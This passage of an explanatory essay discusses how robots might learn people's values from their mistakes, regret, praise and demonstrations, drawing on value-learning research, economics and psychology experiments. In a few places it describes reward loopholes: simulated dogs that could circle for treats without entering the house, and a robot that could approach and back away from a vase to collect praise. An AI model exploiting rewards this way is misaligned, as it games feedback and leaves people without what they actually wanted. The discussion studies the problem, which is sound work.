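Armstrong himself thinks the assumption only partly works. If a person says "I'm happy with it" to a beloved but formal relative who has just given her the iPhone, she may only be being polite. Whether her words are reliable depends on who is listening and whether she is speaking in private. A robot would need a detailed account of when to believe her, and the more detailed this account becomes, the less simplicity helps separate her values from her errors.

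He suggests asking people which expressions of regret are genuine, or looking for signs of genuine regret in the brain and body. But lies and biases can distort people's answers about their regrets just as they can distort the regrets themselves. He also expects regret to agree with other evidence mainly in everyday life, where people who regret a choice usually avoid repeating it. In unfamiliar situations, what people do, say and regret may conflict.

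Armstrong also warns that a robot relying on this assumption alone might just minimise regret. It could do so without giving people anything they want, for example by hiding how the alternatives turned out. The robot would need other assumptions to recognise this as a failure.

A commenter on the proposal imagined a person who regrets every choice she makes. In the example of the three coffee paths, if she takes path A and wishes she had taken B, the robot infers that she minds a fragile object no more than a metre of travel. If she takes B and wishes she had taken A, it infers that she minds a metre no more than an object. From both regrets together, it would conclude that she minds the two equally, when in fact she minds an object twice as much. Psychologists have measured milder distortions in ordinary people's regrets.

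### Modelling the mistakes

Another approach is to describe particular mistakes in advance. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) consider someone who smokes every day, wants to quit and regrets smoking. A model that treats this person's mistakes as random noise might predict their behaviour well and still get their values wrong.

Their model allows for false beliefs and for temptation. Someone prone to temptation may take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. In one example, a person sets off towards a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop and eats there instead. The model infers either that her behaviour is very noisy or that she failed to foresee the temptation. In the second case, she must value the café more than the donuts, because she set off towards it, but not by enough to resist them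 when she passed the shop.

In another example, a person ate donuts twice and went to the café once, taking a longer route that avoided the donut shop. Someone who simply counted her choices would conclude that she prefers donuts. The model gave a 59% probability that she prefers the café, and a narrow majority (54%) of the 50 people who saw the same trips agreed. The experiment used human judgement as its standard, so it tests whether the model's normative assumptions match people's, but it cannot show that people's assumptions are right.

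Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn biases from data in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, since no list of biases is likely to be complete. They describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. She probably misjudged how long it would take. A robot with the wrong theory of her bias might conclude that she enjoys writing all night, and delete the paper so that she can write it again.

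Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the planners of 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator, using 8,000 demonstrations in small grid worlds. Some demonstrators were short-sighted, and others were overconfident. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they added an assumption. In one version, they gave the network the true reward function for 7,000 of the demonstrations. In another, they started the network as a near-perfect planner and then adjusted it to the data.

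They then measured how much of the maximum reward a robot would earn by acting on what the network had learned.

| What the robot assumed about the demonstrator | Average share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Always chooses the best action | 67.0% |
| Usually chooses better actions, with random errors | 79.7% |
| Unknown planner, but some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Unknown planner, but close to rational | 86.4% |
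| Unknown planner, with neither assumption | 2.6% |

The network in the last row still predicted behaviour well. For a demonstrator who always planned perfectly, it predicted 72% of moves in new layouts, compared with 64% for the network that began near rationality. It had learned a planner and a reward function that together fitted the behaviour, but the reward function was almost unrelated to what the demonstrator wanted. This supports Armstrong and Mindermann's argument in practice and shows how much a modest assumption can help.

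The networks planned imprecisely, though. With a perfect demonstrator, an exact planning method earned 98.1% of the maximum reward, while the networks earned about 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning biases. Their results support this for demonstrators without random noise. But for five of the six noisy demonstrators, the exact method did worse than the network that knew some of the rewards, and for two of them it earned less than 9%.

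### When a known mistake is informative

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, asked how much a robot could learn about a person's values if it already knew the person's bias. They simulated several biases, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. In small random environments, biased behaviour could reveal more than perfectly rational behaviour, if the bias had the right strength and the robot saw enough behaviour. This was true of every bias except one modelled on people's uneven response to gains and losses.

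Their driving example shows why. A simulated driver has to merge into traffic, and a robot has to infer how much she values speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead all merged in much the same way, however much they valued speed, so the robot learned almost nothing about their values. Among drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead, those who cared a lot about speed went off the road to overtake the car in front, so their poor planning revealed what they valued.

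However, the robot benefited only because the study assumed it knew how the drivers planned. When it wrongly treated a biased person's errors as random noise, it could reach worse conclusions than if it had ignored her behaviour. A robot that knew the type of bias but not its exact strength often did better than one that assumed random noise. All the people were simulated, and the study does not show how a robot would find out which bias a real person has.

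*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests a broader assumption called *resource rationality*, which treats many errors as the result of using limited time, memory and attention sensibly. A person who misses the best path round the vase may have stopped looking once she found a good one. The assumption would count strongly against the anti-rational explanation, since consistently choosing the worst path would take as much planning as choosing the best. It also gives more weight to decisions people have thought about longer. But it is still a normative assumption, and it would not help with errors not caused by limited resources.

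### How economists treat mistaken choices

Economists face the same problem when they judge whether a policy makes people better off. Traditionally, they assume that people choose well, and infer what is good for people from their choices. Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, argue that even perfectly rational choices are not enough to show what is good for a person. Someone might always choose cake over a painful death, yet be happiest if somebody imposed the death on her without offering a choice. Her choices are consistent with this possibility, so we need common sense to rule it out.

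In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008), Kőszegi and Rabin propose identifying a mistake in cases where it is obvious what people want, then using that mistake to interpret cases where it isn't. They assume that a person likes money equally however a coin lands. If she bets on tails after six heads in a row, even though betting on heads would give her a better chance of winning the same money, the natural explanation is that she thinks tails is "due", an error known as the gambler's fallacy.

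Suppose that after six heads she also asks for blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. After six tails, she asks for the reverse. Each time she asks for blueberries on the outcome she wrongly thinks is more likely, so she probably prefers them. A robot that mistook her error for a love of betting on change could not infer this preference.

People can also identify their own mistakes. In an experiment in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, participants first said which rules of rational choice they wanted to follow. They then chose between lotteries and could reconsider choices that broke those rules. Many changed their choices to follow the rules. This supports treating some corrections as better evidence of values than the original choices. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite earlier work in which people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their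 minds after hearing an argument. A person's considered view can therefore depend on which arguments she has heard.

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to avoid judging people's underlying aims. Roughly, they rank one option above another only if people never choose the second when the first is available. Bernheim, in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, defends this approach on the grounds that the alternatives may rely on assumptions nobody can verify. But if the smoker sometimes smokes and sometimes refuses a cigarette in the same situation, the rule cannot rank the two. If she always smokes when she can, it ranks smoking higher, even if she regrets it. Bernheim and Rangel allow for refinements, but an economist who discounts some of her choices as mistakes must again say which ones.

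Kőszegi and Rabin admit that their method can show that someone made a mistake without showing why. They describe a pregnant woman who plans to give birth without anaesthetics but asks for them during labour. She may have underestimated the pain, in which case the anaesthetics were the better choice for her. Or she may have lacked the self-control to carry out her plan, in which case it would have been better to hold her to it.

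Regret may not settle this. If she regrets the anaesthetics a week later, she may be right that she gave in too easily. But she is no longer in pain, so she may be underestimating it again. Her regret shows what she wants when she isn't in pain, which the robot already knew from her plan. The robot would learn more by finding out whether she would make the same choice in a second labour, and why.

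### When a choice changes the person

*A Simple Experienced Choice Model (2026)* describes people whose mistakes disappear once they have experienced the options. If people are like this, it would be a good reason to trust hindsight, because a person who has seen the vase break knows more about what that is like. But the experience may also change what she cares about.

The philosopher Elizabeth Harman examined this problem in a 2009 paper on "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning. Such reasoning is often sensible, as when a person decides to work tonight because she will be glad tomorrow that she did. But suppose a fourteen-year-old girl is deciding whether to have a child now or wait until she is older. If she has a child now, she will love that child and be glad she didn't wait. Harman argues that her gladness could be reasonable even if waiting would have been the better choice. It comes from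 her attachment to a particular child, who would not exist if she had waited.

Regret can mislead for the same reason. Someone who moves abroad and comes to love her new city may regret not moving sooner. Her regret doesn't show that staying was a mistake by the values she had then. If a robot treats it as a correction of her earlier choice, it replaces her old values with her new ones without evidence that the old ones were wrong.

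One reply is that many regrets don't involve a change of this kind. A person who regrets letting the robot hurry past the vase probably cared about the vase all along. Her regret is better evidence if she objected to such risks beforehand, or if she had forgotten the vase was there.

The robot could also consider how the girl would have felt if she had waited. She would probably have loved a later child and been glad she waited. If she would be glad either way, her gladness isn't evidence of which choice was better, just as regret isn't evidence when a person regrets everything. It may help to ask what she would now advise another girl of fourteen, since her love for her own child has less bearing on that question. She might be glad of her own choice and still recommend waiting.

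These questions help separate a new attachment from a judgement about the choice, but they don't determine whether her earlier or later values should count when the two really differ. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that it is unclear what aligning a system with a person's preferences would mean once those preferences change. Prioritising the later values would be another normative assumption, which is risky if the system can influence what she comes to value.

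## What psychology finds about learning and teaching through errors

A robot that learns from people's mistakes needs people to notice those mistakes and tell it about them. It also has to understand what people mean by their praise, complaints and corrections. Psychologists have studied both problems, mostly without robots. Some experiments test how well people learn from being wrong, and others test what people mean to convey when they reward, punish or demonstrate.

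### When errors help people learn

Early learning theorists such as B. F. Skinner worried that making an error would entrench it. Metcalfe, Xu and colleagues (2024) report that experiments mostly don't support this. Guessing wrong before seeing the right answer usually helps people remember it.

Metcalfe (2017) reviewed the laboratory evidence in *Learning from Errors* and concluded that feedback is crucial, including analysis of the reasoning that led to the mistake. People also correct an error more readily if they were confident about it. For example, someone who is sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia is more likely to remember the correction than someone who was guessing. Psychologists call this *hypercorrection*, though *Two Failures to Replicate the Derring Effect* notes a 2018 paper that questions it. "Derring" means making errors deliberately, and the two failed replications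 are a reason to doubt that deliberate errors help in the same way.

Metcalfe points out that teachers can also learn from a student's errors. If a student adds 1/2 and 1/3 and gets 2/5, her teacher can see that she added the tops and the bottoms separately. A robot could likewise use a person's error to work out what she believed when she made it.

### Learning less from failure than from success

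Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019), in *Not Learning From Failure*, ran five studies with 1,674 people and found that failure undermined learning. In one version of their task, participants saw two symbols and guessed which one meant an animal in an ancient script. The researchers randomly told them they were right or wrong. Later, participants saw the same two symbols and were asked which one meant a non-living object.

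There were only two options, so even a person who was told her guess was wrong could infer that the other symbol was the animal. Participants still learned less from failure, even though they earned a bonus for correct answers on the test. When more than 300 American telemarketers answered questions about customer service, those who were told they were wrong did no better than chance on the test.

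In a later review, *You Think Failure is Hard?*, Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach argue that failure threatens people's self-esteem, so they stop paying attention. People who received failure feedback reported lower self-esteem, which partly explained their lower scores. In another study, people who received failure feedback remembered fewer of their own answers than people who received no feedback. Failure is also harder to learn from because it takes an extra step of reasoning.

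If self-esteem is the problem, other people's failures should be easier to learn from. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach had some participants watch someone else answer and receive feedback. These observers learned as much from that person's failures as from their successes.

In *Failure to Learn From Failure is Mitigated by Loss-Framing*, Keith, Horvath and colleagues (2021) repeated the symbol task with 520 people and varied the conditions. Some participants started with a sum of money and lost part of it for each wrong answer, instead of earning money for each right one. The final payment was the same either way. In a second experiment, some participants also saw the correct answer after each guess.

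| Condition | Correct on the test after failure | Correct on the test after success |
|---|---|---|
| Money gained for right answers | 52% | 88% |
| Money lost for wrong answers | 70% | 79% |
| Told only "correct" or "incorrect" | 62% | 86% |
| Also shown the correct answer | 75% | 85% |

The original effect appeared again in the first and third rows. In the other two, the remaining gaps could have been due to chance. The evidence of a benefit is stronger for the money than for showing the correct answers, which had a statistically clear benefit only after the researchers adjusted for personality differences. People did not learn more from failure than from success in any condition.

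Keith and Frese, two of the researchers, had expected errors to be more useful. As evidence that errors help people learn, they cite their own 2008 meta-analysis of error management training, which encourages trainees to make errors and learn from them, among other work. They suggest that people at work usually have more to lose than participants in a guessing game, and more chance to discuss what they should have done. A wrong guess about an unknown symbol may hardly feel like a failure.

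### Is it really a failure to learn?

A 2025 paper, *Commentary on Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019)*, offers a different explanation. Suppose a person ignores the feedback and sticks with her first guess about which symbol is the animal. On the test, she will pick the other symbol as the object, which is correct only if her first guess was right. She would seem to have learned from success but not from failure, although she learned nothing from either.

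A calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose people learn the answer 40% of the time after either kind of feedback, and otherwise stick with their first guess 80% of the time. They would score 40% + 0.8 × 60% = 88% after success, but only 40% + 0.2 × 60% = 52% after failure. These match the scores in the first row of the table, even though we assumed people learn equally well from both.

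The commentary also reports its own version without any feedback, which found the same pattern. The result about other people's failures doesn't show which explanation is right. Observers have no first guess of their own to stick with, so both explanations predict that the gap will disappear for them. The finding that people forget their own answers after failure fits the self-esteem explanation better.

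In *Reply to “A Tendency to Answer Consistently Can Generate Apparent Failures…”*, the original researchers accept that consistency matters in some tasks but deny that it explains their results. They argue that it could do so only if people thought they should stick with their first intuition even after learning something new. But Fishbach (2026), in *Learning from Failure Is Like Learning from Unsolicited Advice*, counts two obstacles in the same task: the tendency to answer consistently and the urge to avoid threatening information. How much each contributes is still unclear.

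Fishbach also explains that her findings and Metcalfe's can both be true because people tend to learn less from failure than from success, but more from failure than from reading the questions and answers without trying to answer. Culture may matter too. The Association for Psychological Science's *Do We Really Learn From Our Mistakes?* mentions a study in which Japanese participants persisted longer after failing than after succeeding.

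### Surgeons and their colleagues

KC, Staats and Gino (2013), in *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, looked for the same pattern in work where failure is serious. They used ten years of records, covering 6,516 operations, to study 71 surgeons in Massachusetts who were learning to operate on a beating heart. They counted an operation as a failure if the patient died in hospital afterwards.

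An increase of one standard deviation in a surgeon's own past successes was associated with a 46% improvement in outcomes, while an equivalent increase in the surgeon's own past failures was associated with a 76% decline. An equivalent increase in failures by colleagues at the same hospital was associated with a 37.5% improvement, though this result was only marginally significant.

KC and colleagues suggest that people blame their own failures on bad luck and other people's failures on what those people did. A surgeon who thinks she was unlucky has little reason to change her technique. However, the records cannot show whether the surgeons thought this way. The researchers adjusted for lasting differences between surgeons and for patients' known risks, but these adjustments can miss other causes of death.

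The number of earlier failures may also matter. Lee and Park (2024), in *Giving up learning from failures?*, studied 307 heart surgeons in California and found that they learned from their own failures up to a threshold and then stopped. This is more hopeful than KC and colleagues' finding, at least for a surgeon's first few failures.

### What machines share with human learners

A robot has no self-esteem to protect, so it need not ignore unwelcome feedback. If it knows that one of two paths is right, it can learn as much from "wrong" as from "right". But with more options, failure becomes less informative for robots as well as people. If only one of ten paths is right, "right" identifies it, while "wrong" still leaves nine possibilities. A correction that supplies a better path can therefore teach a robot much more than a complaint.

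The robot still depends on people to report what went wrong. Fishbach notes that teachers share their successes but keep their failures private, even when they can share anonymously. Anonymity should remove much of the embarrassment, so another reason may be that people don't see that their failures are useful.

She describes a game that separates these two reasons. Players can open one of three boxes, which contain a gain of 80 cents, a gain of 20 cents and a loss of 20 cents. Before choosing, they can ask where either the small gain or the loss is. If they know where the loss is, they can open one of the other two boxes and win 50 cents on average. If they know where the small gain is, their best choice is to gamble on the other two, which wins only 30 cents on average. About a third of players still asked about the small gain. They were not protecting their self-esteem, because nobody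 had failed at anything yet.

These results suggest that people will tell a robot too little about their own mistakes. Suppose a person guides the robot's arm into a vase. She may say nothing, forget what she did or blame the robot. She has less reason to keep quiet if the robot broke the vase by itself. A robot that relies on complaints could therefore learn far less about her errors than about its own. No experiment described here tested this with robots, but the possibility is a reason to record mistakes as they happen instead of asking about them later.

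### Rewards and punishments as messages

When people do respond to a mistake, they may intend more than reward or punishment. Suppose an owner wants her dog to walk along a path to the house without trampling the garden. She might use treats as reinforcement, expecting the dog to do whatever earns the most treats, or as communication, expecting the dog to understand that a treat means "that was right".

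Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, designed a game to test whether people use rewards and punishments to communicate or to reinforce behavior. The game used a three-by-three grid, with a path running up the left side and along the top to a house. The other four squares were garden. Thirty-nine people watched virtual dogs take one step each and responded to each step with feedback ranging from a mild shock (−1) to treats (+1).

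People tended to reward each correct step, including steps out of the garden, which created a loophole. A dog could walk up the path, cut back through the garden and return to the start, earning an average of 1.20 points per lap. A dog that wanted only to maximise its rewards would keep walking in circles and never enter the house. Of the 39 participants, 36 left at least one such loophole, based on their own judgments of which rewards would outweigh which punishments for a dog.

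The researchers then had people train computer programs that learned during the game. Some programs learned to maximise their rewards, while others treated rewards as evidence of what the trainer wanted. People taught both kinds to stay on the path, but only the second kind reliably learned to enter the house. Simulated trainers could teach both kinds by mainly rewarding the dog for reaching the house. The human trainers didn't switch to this strategy, even when a program was exploiting the rewards they gave.

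Other experiments also suggest that people use punishment as a message. *Punishment: Incentive or Communication?* reports that people expect a punishment that communicates something but does not harm the wrongdoer to work as well as a harmful one.

A robot that treats praise as the goal will learn the wrong reward function. In the coffee example, a person might say "good" whenever the robot moves away from the vase. The robot could then keep getting praise by repeatedly approaching the vase and backing away, although the person only wants it to stay clear.

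The amount of praise can mislead a robot too. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) reports an earlier version of the dog experiment, in which 37 people trained one dog over eight days. The trainers praised correct steps less as the dog improved. The steps were as desirable as before, but the dog needed less encouragement. A robot that treated praise as a measure of value would conclude that the steps had become less valuable.

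The robot would have to work out which lesson a person is trying to teach, rather than treat every reward as a sign that the last step was right. In the 2019 experiment, 16 of the 39 participants rewarded almost any step onto the path, even when the dog was walking away from the house. They may have been teaching the dog to stay on the path before teaching it where to go.

### Showing and doing

People also change their demonstrations when they know somebody is learning from them. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a cook who makes a point of washing her hands after touching raw chicken so that a beginner will notice.

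Their model starts with an observer who assumes that the cook is simply doing the task and who infers her reward function R from what she does. The cook then chooses her demonstration j with this observer in mind:

P(j | R) ∝ P(observer infers R | j)^α

The better a demonstration would convey the right reward function, the more likely the teacher is to choose it. A larger α strengthens her preference for the clearest demonstrations.

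The researchers tested the model on a grid with three colours of tile. Each colour was either safe or carried a two-point penalty, and participants knew which were safe. One group just played for points, while the other also earned points for how well somebody else did after watching them. The first group took efficient routes to the goal. The second group took detours to cross several safe colours, and some walked back and forth between them.

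A standard inverse reinforcement learning program learned more accurately from the second group, even though it assumed that group was just doing the task. This is encouraging, but the experiment didn't penalize extra steps on safe tiles. Exaggeration could do more harm where it is penalized.

Suppose a person wants the robot to notice the vase, so she demonstrates a five-metre path that swings wide of every fragile object. Path A also avoids them all and is only three metres long. If the robot assumes that she always shows the path she likes best, it will infer that 5b ≤ 3b, where b is the cost of each metre, which can't be true if she minds distance at all. The robot would mistake her emphasis for indifference to distance, and the same could happen if she exaggerated a correction.

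### When a robot assumes that people are teaching

A robot could allow for this by assuming that people are trying to teach it, but that assumption creates a different risk. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) describes a robot that has to work out whether it may walk on the grass. It sees a person stay on the pavement. If she is just walking somewhere, she would choose the pavement half the time when grass is allowed and every time when it is forbidden. A robot that at first considers both equally likely should therefore lower the chance that grass is allowed to one in three.

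If walking on the grass were allowed, a teacher would walk on it to show this. So if a person stays off the grass and the robot assumes she is teaching, it will be certain that grass is forbidden. If she was only walking to work, the robot has mistaken an arbitrary choice for evidence that walking on the grass is bad.

Milli and Dragan prove that, when the person and robot share the same goal, expecting teaching from someone who isn't teaching is at least as bad as failing to notice that somebody is. A robot that expects no teaching is, by definition, the best partner for someone who isn't teaching, so a robot that expects teaching can do no better with her. If she starts to teach the robot that expects no teaching, the result should be at least as good as before, because she is adapting her behaviour to help it.

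Milli and Dragan also tested both kinds of robot on demonstrations from the coloured-tile experiment. The robot that expected teaching did worse than the other with people who were just playing, as the proof predicts. It also did slightly worse with people trying to teach, though this difference was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that people vary in how much they teach, but letting the robot estimate this for each person made no difference.

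When learning from demonstrations, it may be safer for a robot to assume that people are just doing the task, even if the robot misses part of what they are trying to show. The dog experiments do not support a similar rule for praise, since the programs that took rewards at face value were the ones that never learned to go into the house. Milli and Dragan propose building robots that people find easier to teach.

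## What psychology finds about felt regret

People decide when to praise or punish, and may do so to teach a lesson. They have less control over what they regret, so felt regret might be more reliable evidence of what they disvalue. Experiments can show what causes regret, and whether it grows or fades for reasons unrelated to a person's values, but they cannot prove Armstrong's assumption that regret reveals what people want.

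### How regret arises

Regret depends on comparing what happened with what another choice would have brought. *The Involvement of the Orbitofrontal Cortex in the Experience of Regret* (Camille, Coricelli and colleagues, 2004) studied this comparison with a gambling game. *Cerebellar damage impairs the self-rating of regret feeling in a gambling task*, a later study that reused the game, describes the rules. On each turn, a participant sees two wheels of fortune and picks one. Each wheel has two segments, each worth a gain or loss of 50 or 200 units of play money. The size of a segment shows how likely it is.

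With *partial feedback*, participants see only the result of the wheel they picked. With *complete feedback*, they also see what the other wheel would have paid. Someone who loses 50 under partial feedback may be disappointed, but she doesn't know whether the other wheel would have been better. Under complete feedback, she may learn that it would have won her 200.

Camille and colleagues found that when people chose between two gambling wheels, their feelings depended on the result they had missed as well as the one they got. A win of 50 felt worse if the other wheel would have paid 200 than if it would have lost 200. Participants learned from these feelings to choose in ways that reduced later regret. Patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, reported no regret and did not try to avoid it.

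Coricelli, Critchley and colleagues (2005) scanned the brains of 15 healthy volunteers during a similar game. The volunteers became more averse to regret as the game went on. The brain activity that accompanied regret also appeared just before they chose, which suggests that they were anticipating regret.

These results create two problems for a robot that learns from regret. First, a person may express no regret because she never found out how the alternative would have turned out, so her silence is weak evidence that she was satisfied with her choice. Second, people may choose partly to avoid regret. If someone picks a wheel that pays less on average because she dreads seeing the other one win, a robot could misjudge how much she wants the money.

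### Actions and missed chances

Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec argued in 1995 that people regret their actions more in the short term and their failures to act more in the long term. *A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets* (Richardson and Gilovich, 2023) describes one of the original experiments, which involved 32 people at bus stops and laundromats in Ithaca, New York. Each person thought of the action and the inaction they most regretted from the past week, and did the same for their whole life. 53% regretted the action more when considering the past week, while 84% regretted the inaction more when considering their whole life.

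Gilovich and Medvec offered several explanations for why, over time, people come to regret inaction more than action. People do more to put right a regretted action, and they work harder to make peace with it. They also tend to romanticise what would have happened if they had acted, and the worries that held them back seem less serious as time passes. The last two explanations are reasons to be careful with old regrets. Someone who regrets turning down a job abroad may have forgotten how much she would have missed her family.

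Richardson and Gilovich repeated the experiment at a science museum in Chicago, where 2,600 visitors wrote their regrets on cards. Of those considering the last few days, 58% regretted the action more, compared with 51% of those considering their whole life. The difference was in the predicted direction but much smaller than in the original experiment. Richardson and Gilovich suggest that many visitors were young and had not had long to regret their missed chances.

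Other evidence fits this explanation. In Pink's survey of 4,489 Americans, reported in *Why missed opportunities haunt us*, 20-year-olds had about as many regrets about action as about inaction, while older people mostly regretted inaction. In Nolte and colleagues' study of 90 American adults, described in Neuroscience News' *Why Regret Loses Its Sting as We Age*, older people's regrets were also more often about inaction. Nolte cautions that this could be a difference between generations rather than an effect of age.

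Yeung and Feldman repeated four of the original experiments in 2022. According to FORRT's *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret*, an entry in an online record of replications, three of the repeats supported the original findings, though with weaker effects. The fourth, which repeated the same experiment as the museum study, did not. Most of this evidence is American, but Gilovich, Wang and colleagues reported in 2003 that people in China, Japan and Russia also regretted inactions more often when looking back on their lives.

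If the pattern holds for regrets about robots, when a robot asks for feedback will affect what it learns. A household robot that listens for complaints after each task would hear more about what it was told to do than about what nobody thought to ask for, and it might conclude that people mostly want it to do less.

### How often and how strongly

The most common regrets are not always the most intense. In *What Makes for the Most Intense Regrets?*, Towers, Williams and colleagues (2016) wrote to 3,000 people chosen at random from New Zealand's electoral roll and analysed 500 replies describing their greatest regret. Inactions made up 54% of these regrets, but regrets about actions were slightly more intense. *Investigating the content and correlates of undergraduate students' academic regrets* found a similar difference in intensity among students on a computer science course.

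Regrets about action and inaction may also differ in the kind of feeling they involve. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman thought that long-term regrets about inaction were mostly wistful and not very troubling. He tested this with his opponents, Gilovich and Medvec, and they report in *Varieties of regret* that regretted actions mainly provoked "hot" emotions such as anger. A robot that judged a regret by how upset a person sounded would therefore tend to give more weight to actions than to inaction.

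Towers and colleagues also compared several possible causes of intense regret. The best predictor was whether the decision had broken one of the person's own rules for living, such as putting family first. Regrets were also more intense when they were about relationships or when the decision had seemed unjustified at the time.

The link with personal rules is some of the better evidence that regret reflects values. But participants described their regret first and then considered whether the decision had broken a rule, so a strong regret may have made them more likely to find one. They were also recalling decisions made an average of 22 years earlier.

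### Ideals, duties and opportunities

People regret failing to be who they hoped to be, such as by never learning the piano, and failing to be who they felt obliged to be, such as by not visiting a sick friend. *The ideal road not taken* (Davidai and Gilovich, 2018) reports six studies in which people's most enduring regrets more often concerned their ideals than their duties. When asked for their biggest regret in life, 76% of participants named one about an ideal.

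This does not mean that people care less about their duties. Davidai and Gilovich found that people act sooner to deal with a failure of duty, which partly explains the difference. Someone who forgets to visit a friend in hospital can apologise and go the next day, and a year later she may no longer regret it. A robot that learned only from lasting regrets would underestimate how much she minds letting a friend down.

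People also regret what they think they could have changed. *What we regret most . . . and why* combined 11 studies that ranked people's regrets. Education came first, followed by career, romance, parenting, the self and leisure. Further experiments linked this order to how much opportunity people saw in each area of life. A person may think a serious illness is far worse than an unfinished degree, but regret only the degree because she could have finished it. Regret is therefore a poor guide to how bad people consider things outside their control.

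### When a good bet loses

People tend to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when they know luck was involved. Psychologists call this *outcome bias*. In a 1988 experiment by Jonathan Baron and John Hershey, participants read about a physician who decided to operate on a 55-year-old man with heart trouble. The operation would relieve his pain and was expected to lengthen his life, but 8% of patients died from it. Participants rated the physician's thinking as better if the patient survived than if he died, although the physician had known the same facts in both cases.

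The participants Baron and Hershey asked agreed that they should not take the outcome into account when judging a decision, but they did so anyway. In other cases involving gambles, participants judged a choice to be better if the rejected option turned out badly. They were judging other people's decisions, so these results are only indirect evidence about regret, but regret involves the same comparison with the rejected option.

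Suppose again that if the robot takes the short way past the vase, it has a one-in-ten chance of breaking it, and that the person loses 50 points if it breaks. Her average loss is then 5 points. The long way is safe, but this time the coffee goes cold and she loses 8 points. The short way is the better choice, so its technical regret is zero. She sends the robot that way and the vase breaks. She regrets her choice because she would have lost only 8 points if she had chosen the long way.

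Her regret is good evidence that she minds losing the vase, but it does not show that she chose badly. If the robot treats the regret as a correction and always takes the long way, she will lose 800 points over 100 trips, compared with about 500 if it takes the short way.

Hearing more regrets would not help the robot. If it kept taking the short way and she replaced the vase each time it broke, she would have about ten regrets in 100 trips, all favouring the long way. To get the right answer, the robot would also have to count her relief on the other 90 trips. If her feelings matched what she gained or lost by her choice, the ten regrets would add up to 420 points for the long way (10 × 42), and the 90 moments of relief would add up to 720 points for the short way (90 × 8). The difference of 300 points is what the short way saves her over the 100 trips. But hardly anyone would report relief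 90 times, and she might not even notice that the vase had been at risk.

### Hindsight and attention

*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to think, once we know what happened, that it was more likely than it seemed beforehand. In a 1975 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them that the war had ended in one of four ways, then asked how likely each ending had been. People gave a higher probability to the ending they had been told about, even when it was false, and were largely unaware that it had influenced them.

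A fairly small error of this kind could change how a person judges her own decision. In the vase example, the short way is better if the chance of breakage is below 16%, because 16% of 50 is 8. If the true chance was 10% but she now remembers it as 20%, she will think she should have known better. The robot could guard against this by recording her estimate of the risk before each trip.

Regret also depends on which alternatives a person has in mind. In *What You See is What You Regret*, Petrova, Madibekov and colleagues had people bet on one of 36 numbers in a roulette game. On some turns, the screen listed a few "hot" numbers. After losing, participants rated their regret from 0 to 100. In the larger of two roulette studies, with 98 people, regret was about 4 points higher when one of the listed numbers had won than when there was no list. The effect weakened as the list grew longer.

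The hot numbers won more often than they would have by chance, so it may have been reasonable to feel some extra regret about ignoring them. A further study with 48 people avoided this problem. Participants searched for emeralds in a grid of 36 blocks, and on some turns they first picked out a few blocks to consider. This did not affect which block held the emerald, but it raised regret by about 7 points.

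Petrova and colleagues conclude that regret can reflect where a person's attention was and be little guide to how well she decided. The effects were modest, and the choices were unusual because all the options looked alike. Still, a shopping program that reminds people which product they nearly bought might increase their regret without making their choices any worse.

In the roulette game, participants who ignored the hot numbers felt little regret about the number they picked but strongly regretted not picking the winning one. The researchers suggest that hindsight made the winning number seem like one the participants could have had a reason to choose.

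### Regret that people expect to feel

A system could avoid hindsight bias by asking people in advance what they would regret, but people also make mistakes when they predict their regret. Gilbert, Morewedge and colleagues studied this in 2004 with passengers at a subway station. Passengers who imagined missing a train expected to feel much more regret if they missed it narrowly than by several minutes. Among passengers who had missed their train, the margin made much less difference.

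The researchers found the same error among students who narrowly or clearly lost a contest. They suggest that people are better at avoiding self-blame than they expect. Someone who has just missed a train, for example, can blame the ticket barrier or the crowd on the stairs. The researchers add that people who pay to avoid future regret may be buying emotional insurance they don't need. A robot that relied on people's predictions of regret could take a long detour to prevent a regret that would have been mild.

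If people are good at avoiding self-blame, the regret they actually feel may also be misleading. The vase's owner might feel little regret because she has decided that the robot was at fault, even though she minds the loss just as much. To find out how much the breakage matters to her, it would be better to ask her about the vase than about her regret.

### Letting people revise their choices

Another way to identify mistakes is to show people a conflict in their choices and let them decide what to change. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck tested this with 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University. They used six rules of rational choice. One, *transitivity*, requires a person who prefers A to B and B to C to choose A over C. Another, *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, requires a person who picks A from A, B and C to pick it again when only A and B are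 available.

For each rule, participants decided whether to let it determine their choice or to choose for themselves, with real money at stake. They endorsed the rules about 85% of the time. To see whether people would endorse any rule they were offered, the researchers also offered the opposite of each rule, such as choosing C over A in the transitivity example. Participants endorsed these only about 10% of the time.

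They then chose between lotteries that the researchers had picked to tempt people into breaking the rules. Endorsing a rule did not help people follow it. Those who had endorsed a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not, a difference that could have been due to chance. Finally, participants saw each conflict with an explanation, and could change their lottery choices, give up the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

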